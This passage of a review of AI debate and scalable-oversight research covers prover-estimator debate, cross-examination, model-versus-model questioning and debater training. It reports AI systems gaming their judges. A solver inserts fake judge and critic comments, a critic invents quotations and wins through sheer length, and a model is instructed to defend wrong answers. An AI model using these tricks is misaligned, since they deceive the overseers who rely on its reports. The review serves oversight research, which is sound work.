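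The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew part of the honest argument for a physics problem and reached around 30 claims before expanding half of it. A dishonest debater can truthfully say that an honest argument has many steps and that a single mistake would ruin it. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater defending it and the other insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere.

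An expert may know from experience with similar problems that an argument is wrong. But in a debate, the expert has to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check, which can be much harder than answering the question.

This problem undermined the hope that debate could settle questions in NEXP. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, judges can only trust answers that the debaters have the resources to verify. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, debate is limited to a complexity class called MA. Problems in this class have proofs of manageable length that a fast checker can verify using random numbers. Debate may still help people check arguments that they couldn't check alone, but it loses much of the advantage of looking at only a small part of an enormous argument.

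### Estimating doubt instead of finding the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem by making the opponent's job easier. One debater, the prover, presents an argument. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the mistake.

1. The prover answers the question and divides the argument into smaller claims.
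2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one claim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a human can judge the remaining claim directly.

The prover gains points if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it gets the direction wrong. The number of points depends on the size of the error. Before the final round, the error is the mismatch between the estimator's probability for a claim and its probabilities for the smaller claims that support it. In the final round, it is the mismatch between the estimator's probability and the human's judgement.

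The prover can't gain much from an obfuscated argument without knowing where the mistake is. Suppose it divides the argument into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one, that claim is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake among ten more claims in the next round, the error can shrink to about one percentage point.

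Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with not much more computation than the prover can always find probabilities that the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so the prover has to divide the argument into only a few claims at a time.

Instead of cross-examination, this procedure uses a similar precaution. In the final round, the prover has to supply the relevant part of the proof without seeing anything else from the debate, so, like a saved copy, it can't adapt its answer to what has happened.

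For an honest prover to win, the method needs an assumption called stability. Stability means that if each claim's probability changes by less than $\varepsilon$, the conclusion's probability must change by less than $\rho\varepsilon$. The main theorem sets $\rho$ to one half, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the conclusion's probability must change by less than 0.01.

Many correct arguments don't meet this condition. Suppose a proof depends on all 100 of its steps being true. If the estimator gives each step an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that they all are is only about 37%. A dishonest estimator can therefore make a correct proof look doubtful by understating the probability of each step by only one percentage point.

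Without stability, a correct argument may fail, but the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say stability affects the method's usefulness but not its safety.

The researchers suggest making arguments more stable by finding many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote, so that a few small doubts matter much less. But if the evidence isn't independent, the vote can support a wrong answer, so this solution affects safety. In the lighthouse story, three villagers might all say that Ines saw ships, but they may all have heard it from her brother. The procedure doesn't check for this, and the researchers leave open how a human judge should.

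If the assumptions hold and training reaches the equilibrium described in the paper, the prover answers correctly with a probability above $1 - 4\varepsilon$, which is 92% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. This is an average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The paper proves these results mathematically and offers advice for language-model experiments, but reports no experiments of its own. The new procedure also drops the original debate's exchange of arguments and counterarguments. The estimator can give a claim a low probability without having to give the judge a reason.

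## Did asking questions make judges more accurate?

When Khan and colleagues compared static and interactive debates, human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. Questions may help more when the judge has a single adviser, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody seems to have published an accuracy figure for cross-examination, in which the debaters question each other.

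### Debaters questioning each other

The OpenAI team that designed cross-examination thought it helped in practice, but didn't report whether judges reached the target of 90% accuracy under the final rules. The team had planned to show transcripts to crowd workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines, the judge's answer before reading anything and the answer after reading one explanation that might be right or wrong. It dropped this plan, partly because crowd workers rushed and partly because the early debates failed even with better judges. From then on, the researchers mostly tried out new rules among themselves and looked for dishonest strategies that would beat them. This method finds flaws in the rules quickly, but it doesn't produce a success rate, which is why the team had no figure to report.

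No later experiment, with people or models, appears to have measured judges' accuracy when debaters questioned saved copies of each other. In the story experiments, debaters could ask the opponent a question in a speech, but the opponent could ignore it. Michael and colleagues had judges rate, from 1 to 5, how well debaters engaged with the other side's arguments. Human debaters averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 1.6, so a rule requiring answers might have helped.

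Stories may also be a poor test of cross-examination, which is meant to stop a debater from changing what a claim means. Michael and colleagues traced only 8% of the wrong judgements in human debates, or about two debates, to questions that hinged on slight differences in meaning. Cross-examination might still help with physics problems, where shifting definitions were a constant problem, even if it made no difference on stories.

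### Judges questioning debaters

In Khan and colleagues' interactive debates, the judge could write a comment or question between rounds, or twice in a three-round debate. Both debaters saw what the judge wrote. Human judges were no more accurate than in static debates. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

The comparison can't rule out a modest benefit. If the 953 judgements in the main test were spread evenly over static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy, each version had about 240. At 88% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about six percentage points, and probably wider because the judgements covered only 47 questions. Accuracy of 88% also left limited room for improvement.

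Khan and colleagues tested model judges on 400 questions, and every judge did worse in interactive debates than in static ones. However, GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the questions put to the debaters, and the other judges read the same transcripts. Weaker models therefore had to decide using answers to GPT-4-Turbo's questions, which may not have been the ones they needed to ask. The experiment shows that GPT-4-Turbo's questions didn't help, but it is weaker evidence on whether a model benefits from asking its own.

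One possible reason for the drop is that answering a question uses up words. Each debater had 150 words per round, so a debater who used 60 to answer a question about a side issue had 90 left for the best evidence. If a judge asked how much oil the tank holds in the lighthouse story, both debaters would answer, and the honest one might then have no room for the line about the eleven sails. An analysis of the transcripts could confirm or refute this, but Khan and colleagues don't report one.

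Ignored questions don't seem to have been much of a problem for human judges. The honest debater's failure to address a judge's question contributed to only 5% of the wrong judgements in debates. (That percentage includes static debates, where the problem couldn't arise.)

Some individual questions may still have helped, since an average effect of zero is compatible with a few excellent questions and a larger number of useless ones. In the human debate about Pashkov, a judge's question prompted the honest debater to quote the line about the invoice, though the debater might have quoted it anyway.

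Questions also reveal what the judge is thinking, which matters to anyone reusing the transcripts. Khan and colleagues had to remove the human judge's last comment from the earlier New York University debates before training a model judge on them. Judges often wrote there that they were leaning towards one answer, and they were usually right, so the model could have learned to copy that preference instead of weighing the arguments. Seeing the human judge's leanings probably also explains why GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was better calibrated when it judged interactive debates from the human trials.

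### Do longer debates help?

Khan and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds, again on 400 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater or consultant. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after the second round.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the rounds go on, but another of their results points the other way. GPT-4-Turbo, which also chose the best of each debater's 16 drafts, rated the dishonest debater's arguments as less convincing in later rounds and the honest debater's as more convincing. The later rounds may simply have contained little that was new. A common fault of honest debaters in the human trials was repeating quotations from earlier rounds, and Khan and colleagues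 expect that better quotations would stop accuracy from falling.

In consultancy, model judges became more accurate with each added round, from a very low base. With the standard three rounds, model judges reached 54% in consultancy and 76% in debate. Their accuracy in consultancy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(h + 1 - d),$$

where $h$ is the share of honest consultants the judge believes and $d$ is the share of dishonest ones. As rounds were added, the judge believed both kinds less often. Suppose $h$ falls from 0.90 to 0.85 while $d$ falls from 0.80 to 0.65. Accuracy then rises from 55% to 60%, even though the judge now turns away more honest consultants. Khan and colleagues think that continued questioning made the judge less inclined to go along with whatever the consultant said.

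The study didn't vary the number of rounds for human judges. Of the 16 judges who filled in the questionnaire, 44% said more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually made up their minds after the first.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the human judges decided how long to continue. The researchers calculated how much judges learned from start to finish as

$$\log_2\frac{p_{\text{final}}}{p_{\text{initial}}},$$

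where $p$ is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer, and divided by the number of rounds. A judge who goes from 50% to 75% gains about 0.58 bits, and one who drops to 10% loses 2.32. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in human debates but only 0.01 in human consultancies. An extra round cost 0.05 points on the same scale, so the typical round of questioning a human consultant wasn't worth its price.

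These averages don't show how one more round would affect a given session, because judges kept going when they were unsure. Hard questions lead to both long sessions and poor results, so the extra rounds may not have caused the poor results.

### Why a lone adviser is different

In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can point out missing evidence without being asked. With a single consultant, only the judge's questions challenge what the consultant says, so even vague questions would plausibly matter more than in a debate.

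Michael and colleagues report that judges in some consultancies did draw out the right evidence by questioning the adviser carefully. They expect this to get harder with longer sources or with advisers that are better at hiding things. It was easier with GPT-4, which was bad at lying, and judges may sometimes have led it into making a convincing case for the other side. Judges also complained that it was hard to get new quotations out of GPT-4, so their questions may have revealed its behaviour more often than they revealed the missing passage.

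Neither team measured how much the questions contributed to judges' accuracy. All of Michael and colleagues' sessions allowed questions. Even Khan and colleagues' "static" consultancy included questions, which GPT-4-Turbo put to the consultant before the human judge read the exchange. Khan and colleagues therefore compared a model's questions with a person's.

Judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between human and GPT-4-Turbo questioning, though there is a hint that people asked slightly better questions. The statistical evidence for debate's advantage over consultancy was much stronger when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant than when the human judge did. Since accuracy in debate was the same either way, the weaker evidence suggests that human questioning made consultancy a little more accurate, if the groups were of similar size, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

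The experiment with up to six rounds doesn't isolate the effect of the questions either. Each added round of consultancy brought another question and another answer of up to 300 words, which left room for more quotations. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to let a consultant write the same number of words without being asked any questions.

### One model questioning another

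Courtroom cross-examination has also inspired a method for catching factual errors without a debate or a source text. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee has made. The two can be copies of the same model with different instructions.

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it. The examinee answers them one at a time.
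2. The examiner reads the answers and says whether it has follow-up questions. This continues until it has none or has reached the limit of five turns.
3. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the researchers count the claim as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is and whether Hera is connected with marriage. The examinee replies that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner asks for more information about Hymenaeus and then rejects the original claim.

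Cohen and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-3 and LLaMA-7B on 1,000 factual questions from each of four sets. Examiners rephrased their questions, broke claims into parts, tested what a claim implied and asked for evidence. Cohen and colleagues report that the examiners caught more than 70% of the incorrect claims, and that more than 80% of the claims they rejected were incorrect.

The overall accuracy those rates imply depends on how often the examinee is wrong. On PopQA, one of the four sets, ChatGPT got 45.6% of its claims right, so 544 of every 1,000 claims would be wrong. An examiner that caught exactly 70% of the wrong claims, and was right in exactly 80% of its rejections, would catch 381 wrong claims, miss 163, and reject 95 true ones. It would judge 742 claims correctly, compared with 544 for an examiner that rejected everything.

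The models in that test are now very old. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a similar exchange between more recent models, partly using runs from earlier work by Sedoc and colleagues. A "prover" model gives an answer with supporting claims. A "verifier" model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest part, and the prover can add support or change its answer. The table shows how often the prover kept its first answer and the verifier accepted it. The questions come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder.

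| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
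| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku's approval was a useful sign that an answer was correct on GPQA Diamond, but not on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. The verifiers also stopped between a third and nearly half of the correct first answers on GPQA Diamond from getting through unchanged.

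Every version of the experiment allowed the verifier to ask questions, but it could also accept an answer without asking any. The results therefore show how well a model can judge an answer it is free to question, but not how the questions affected its accuracy.

### A mistake and a consistent lie

Cohen and colleagues' method assumes that a wrong claim will probably contradict one of the model's other answers. That is reasonable when the error is a slip. The model that named Hera gave the right answer as soon as the examiner asked directly. But a model defending Hera could have answered that she presides over marriage and that Hymenaeus merely leads the wedding procession. Its answers would then all fit the claim, and the examiner, which has no outside source to check, would find no contradiction.

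Consistency is evidence for a claim only if true claims produce it more often than false ones do. Suppose an examiner starts out thinking a claim has a 50% chance of being wrong, and questioning turns up a contradiction in 70% of wrong claims and 15% of right ones. If no contradiction appears, the chance that the claim is wrong falls to about 26%. But if a liar contradicts itself only as often as an honest model does, the chance stays at 50% however many questions the examiner asks. The same is true of a model that sincerely believes a common misconception and has absorbed all the beliefs that fit with it.

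An examiner working alone can use only contradictions in the answers, but in a debate, an honest debater who knows the subject can also use a consistent answer to decide which step to attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested deliberate lying. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to each against Haiku 4.5, which wasn't told about this instruction. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). In a second version, they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and that the verifier was a smaller model, and Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could be due to chance.

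Both rates are lower than the 15% of Sonnet's sincere mistakes that Haiku accepted on the same set of questions. This doesn't show that lies are easier to catch, because the sincere mistakes were on the 47 questions Sonnet found hardest, which Haiku probably found hard too. The lies covered all 198 questions, including many that Haiku may already have known the answer to. A fairer test would use only questions the verifier can't answer alone, as the story experiments do by hiding the passage. Little can be inferred from these two sets of instructions about a model that has trained against the verifier.

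### When can questions verify an answer?

Zhang and colleagues mainly set out conditions under which a person can safely accept a claim after questioning a single model. The central condition is that a false claim must have a known chance of failing each check, however the model answers. Questions that only ask for an explanation can help the person decide what to check next, but they don't count as evidence.

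One example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions mustn't overlap, then picks one at random and checks the relevant entries against the original records. If there are $J$ requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check exposes the problem with probability at least $1/J$. The model's arguments can't affect the check, because the organiser chooses it at random and the records are fixed.

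People make mistakes when they check things, so the calculation allows for that. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q).$$

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/\bar{q}$, and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 if $\delta$ is 0.05. For a false claim, the score can't rise on average, because the gain from passing at most offsets the risk of failing. Since the score starts at 1, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, so the probability that the organiser accepts a false claim is at most 5%.

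With 100 requirements and a person who checks correctly 90% of the time, the organiser needs a claim to pass more than 300 checks. A true claim must also pass them all, and the checker will almost certainly reject it by mistake at least once. Extra questions therefore make it less likely that a false claim is accepted but more likely that a true one is rejected, and for some tasks no number of questions keeps both errors low.

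Checking works much better when a single check has a good chance of exposing any error. For example, a person can check the product of two large tables of numbers with a random test that a wrong product fails at least half of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person using five such tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. A person who spent the same total effort multiplying the tables in full could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how reliably people do each task, and nobody has tested the procedure with people.

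A judge questioning a consultant about a hidden story doesn't meet the conditions, because there is no list of requirements to draw from and the judge can't look at the records. The nearest equivalent would be to demand extracts from random places in the story. At 500 characters of quotation per turn, a typical story in Michael and colleagues' experiment divides into about 56 extracts. If one of them contained the sentence that refutes the consultant, the judge would need more than 160 random draws to meet the 5% standard, but could read the whole story by requesting the 56 extracts in order.

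## What happens when debaters are optimised to persuade the judge?

In experiments on short stories in 2023 and 2024, making debaters more persuasive either raised the accuracy of model judges or had no clear effect on it. In 2026, debate training on mathematics problems worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

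Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, so it has to work with debaters that have practised winning. An unpractised dishonest debater may concede, or quote a line that ruins its own case. With practice, it may learn to clip quotations misleadingly, as in the lighthouse story. But the honest debater practises too, and may learn to quote the passage about the supply boat in its opening speech. Whether practice helps the judge depends on which side improves more.

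Researchers have optimised debaters by keeping only the model's most persuasive drafts at inference time, or by training the model to write more persuasive arguments.

### Keeping the most persuasive draft

Khan and colleagues relied on selection. For each round of their strongest debates, they used a best-of-16 procedure.

1. The debater writes 16 versions of its argument.
2. The experimenters put each version into the transcript next to the same dummy reply, which says only that the opponent's answer is the best choice.
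3. A preference model, here GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story, reads each transcript. It gives the probability that the debater's answer is correct.
4. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

This procedure doesn't require an answer key, but the dummy reply makes it an easy test. Almost any argument looks convincing beside a reply that offers no evidence. In one example, the preference model gave a probability of over 99.9% to one draft and about 95% to another. The dummy reply is so weak that the procedure doesn't check whether a draft would hold up against a good reply in the same round.

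With GPT-4-Turbo in every role and 16 drafts per argument, the model judge was 76% accurate in debate, 54% in consultancy and 48% with no help. A judge with the full story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between no help and full access.

To find out whether more persuasive debaters helped the judge more, Khan and colleagues needed a measure of persuasiveness. They built 20 debaters from four language models, varying the number of drafts and whether a critic model suggested revisions. Each debater met four others on 291 questions and argued both sides of every question, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected share of wins for debater 1 is

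$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

The rating scale sets Claude 2.1 with a single draft at 0. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts averaged 141 across several model judges, so it should beat single-draft Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates.

The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge picked the correct answer. The same was true when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, although those judges were less accurate overall.

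Much of this trend comes from differences between models. Which model was debating predicted persuasiveness better than the number of drafts did, and a better model also reads a story better. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, who later trained debaters themselves, describe the trend as ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4. Drafts still made a difference, but GPT-4-Turbo's rating stopped improving after 16. (The version with 32 drafts also used a setting that made the drafts more varied, which may have hurt it.)

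The trend was also weaker when GPT-4-Base picked the drafts and GPT-4-Turbo still judged, which suggests that an argument that persuades one model may not persuade another.

Human judges seem to differ from model judges in this way too. In January 2024, they were less accurate with two low-rated debaters than they had been with any of the GPT-4 versions. But their results with the two were very similar, even though one was rated 79 and the other −60. A rating based on model judges is therefore only a rough guide to what helps a human judge.

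### Why did persuasive consultants make the judge worse?

Judge accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters but fell as Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive consultants. They suggest that because the models' ordinary training encourages honesty, the models were already good at defending correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones.

Part of the fall comes from how often the judge agreed with the consultants. Half of the consultants are dishonest, so if a judge believes a share $w$ of them, where $w$ is at least one half, its accuracy can't exceed $1.5 - w$, even if every consultant it rejects is dishonest. Arnesen and colleagues point out that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so its accuracy with them had to be below 60%.

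Debate has no such limit. When two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, even a judge that agrees too readily has to reject one of them.

The contrast between debate and consultancy is a little less impressive than it looks on a graph. It shows that a gullible judge does badly with a persuasive lone adviser, but a more sceptical judge might not get worse as the adviser improved. The problem still matters, because a system trained to please a gullible judge would exploit that gullibility.

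### Did skill help the truth, or did the quotations?

Khan and colleagues argue that accuracy in debate rose because the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grows with skill. They gave each debater separate ratings for defending the correct and incorrect answers. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and the difference was larger for those with higher overall ratings.

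A growing advantage for the honest side and a more accurate judge are nearly the same finding, because when a model debates its own copy, the judge is right whenever the honest copy wins. Under the Elo formula, a 100-point advantage for the honest side implies 64% judge accuracy, and a 200-point advantage implies 76%. It is still reassuring that the researchers saw both results on separate sets of questions.

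Verified quotations may explain why skill helps the honest side more. Every debater in the tournament could use them, but the story usually contains more support for the correct answer. In the lighthouse story, a careful reader defending the correct answer can find the eleven sails, the full tank and the warning about the window, while an equally careful reader defending the wrong answer finds one line about an inch of oil. If the judge trusts only what the software has verified, better reading helps the honest debater more.

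If this is the main reason, the result might disappear without the quotation check. A skilled dishonest debater could then invent a more convincing story instead of searching for support in a weaker set of facts. Removing quotations did lower judge accuracy, but that experiment used only one strength of debater, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts, so it can't show whether accuracy would still have risen with skill. Testing that would require repeating the whole tournament with quotations turned off.

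Quotations can't be the whole explanation, because consultants had them too and the judge still did worse as the consultants improved. The judge seems to have needed both checked evidence and someone to present evidence for the other answer. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence.

### Training a debater and a judge together

In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 debaters that gave one speech each. Each debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer to the alternative, so raising one debater's reward lowered the other's.

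The judge trained at the same time, on the correct answers to 1,586 questions. Radhakrishnan then tested both models on 500 other questions. The table compares judges at three stages of training with "blind" judges, which trained on the same questions but without any arguments.

| Training step | Judge who reads the speeches | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
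| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The 4.6-point improvement came from training the judge. Each row averages over debaters of many strengths, and when Radhakrishnan compared weak and strong debaters in front of the same judge, debater strength had no strong effect on accuracy. The debaters had become more persuasive, and their ratings rose further when best-of-N selection was added to the training. Radhakrishnan thought the lack of a strong effect on accuracy was more likely due to the models' limited ability than to a flaw in debate.

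The debaters didn't learn to quote more, either. After reading about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, Radhakrishnan had the impression that the debaters were getting better at finding the best evidence. The experiment didn't compare debate with consultancy, so it can't show whether having two sides protected the judge from the effects of training.

The blind judges also scored well above 50%, so the arguments themselves added only six to eleven points.

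### Training against a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues found the effect that was missing in 2023. They first trained their small Llama 3 model to imitate debates by humans and GPT-4-Turbo from the earlier experiments, then trained it to win debates against itself.

The training used a variant of direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns to prefer one text in a pair over the other. At each of its two turns, one debater writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each. This produces four finished debates and three pairs of speeches. Each speech's score is the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer across the debates that contain it.

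The usual method would record only which speech in a pair did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches have scores $C_0$ and $C_1$, training aims for a model that prefers speech 0 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(C_0 - C_1)}}.$$

With scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the target is about 80%. If the scores are almost equal, the target is close to 50%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise.

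The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from the earlier experiments, and it stayed the same while the debaters improved. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time and was overconfident. In consultancy, the researchers also instructed it to trust only genuine quotations.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only to imitate earlier debates. Training never used the correct answers, but judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater. This gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-6}$). The tests covered 433 questions.

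A consultant trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge believed it 36% of the time before training and about half of the time afterwards. Judge accuracy showed no clear trend, whereas Khan and colleagues had seen it fall. The judge here was more sceptical, which may explain the difference, because the rate at which it believed consultants was still far below 100%.

Across all stages of training, the judge's accuracy averaged 77% in debate, 75% in double consultancy and 68% with a single consultant. When the judge read a consultant's case for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two verdicts, accuracy was 72%, so reading the two cases together seems to have helped.

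The researchers also trained models for debates with one speech per side. Neither side can rebut the other, so the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy, and the only difference is how the models were trained. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with debaters than with consultants at every stage the researchers tested, though the difference at the last stage wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that competing against an opponent taught the model more useful habits, even when it couldn't respond to that opponent.

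One such habit, which the consultant didn't learn, was quoting more. By the end, 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech repeated its first. The debaters' skill also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o. Their win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who seem to have learned more about the quirks of one judge.

Training may have made the judge more accurate by teaching the debaters to provide more evidence. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Arnesen and colleagues didn't test what would have happened if the trained debater had quoted no more than before. They also didn't train a debater without the quotation check.

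### When the critic learned to exploit the judge

All of that training used stories and checked quotations, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a stronger model on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge provides the rewards. Reward hacking means earning higher rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes, without getting better at the task.

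In the baseline, one model wrote a solution and a weaker judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. The model was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

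Nobody assigned the solver an answer, and the judge could read the whole problem and solution. The experiment had no verified quotations, and the judge had no calculator or code, so it could check the mathematics only through its own reasoning. When it tried to solve the problems itself, it got 66.7% right.

In the baseline, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to put comments in its solutions that were made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such comments.

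In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch if letter 8 has already been typed. The solver answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, though the secretary could have typed it earlier or received it later in the afternoon. The solver then added several remarks written as if by the critic and the judge, saying that the logic was sound, and the judge accepted the wrong answer.

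With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the solver's accuracy didn't collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

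The two-point gain is also less certain than their statistics imply. They compared four debate runs with three baseline runs and, as they acknowledge, overstated the certainty by counting several attempts at the same problem as independent.

These results all come from debates that limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer texts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and procedures, "hacking the judge is the default outcome from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the players. They also note that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

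Khan and colleagues found the same bias in 2023. When they asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer arguments higher, so the researchers rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Some of the good results with optimised debaters on stories may therefore also depend on a word limit.

A limit didn't make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solver losing, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. With a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first, the critic bluffed, routinely inventing direct quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. These bluffs easily swayed the judge.

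The experimenters had both the problem and the solution, so a text search could have caught invented quotations from either. Judges in the story experiments got a warning about such quotations, but this judge had to compare the texts itself and often didn't. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's performance, but the solver also learned to use capital letters and to accuse the critic.

The critic's difficulty in convincing the judge of the truth may be more worrying than its bluffing. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

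### How much stronger were the debaters?

Selecting from 16 drafts puts only mild pressure on a debater. If a model produces a trick once in a thousand drafts, a set of 16 will contain it less than 2% of the time. Training can make a rare trick habitual, as it did with the solver's fake comments. The results of Khan and colleagues are therefore weak evidence of what a debater would learn over thousands of rewarded attempts.

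*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a later paper on selection, reports that debate without training reliably helped only when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than a judge who had read only the opening argument, and the judge had to treat the critic's position as a claim to check. A more capable critic would meet the first condition more easily, but wouldn't make the judge more careful about checking its position.

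The training experiments optimised debaters more strongly, but the debaters had little advantage over their judges. The debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained was a much smaller model than its judge, and its only advantage was having read the story. In the mathematics experiment, the trained solver was about eight points more accurate than the judge would have been alone. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge, such as the long arguments with a hidden mistake that defeated debaters at OpenAI. Their own debater, with 8 billion parameters, may have been too weak to construct such an argument.

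## Do the results hold beyond short stories?

Debate usually beat consultancy on other material too, but when nothing was hidden from the judge, it often did no better than letting the judge answer alone. A hidden short story is convenient for an experiment because everyone accepts it as the authority on the right answer, an honest debater can read all of it, it is fiction, and the judge has no opinion about it beforehand. Later researchers usually dropped several of these features at once, so it's hard to tell how much each one mattered.

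### Hidden texts that aren't stories

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on 128 questions from each of nine sets. (The mathematics training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues came later.) In three of the sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. One used the familiar science-fiction stories, and another used BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and the text was an expert's explanation of the right answer.

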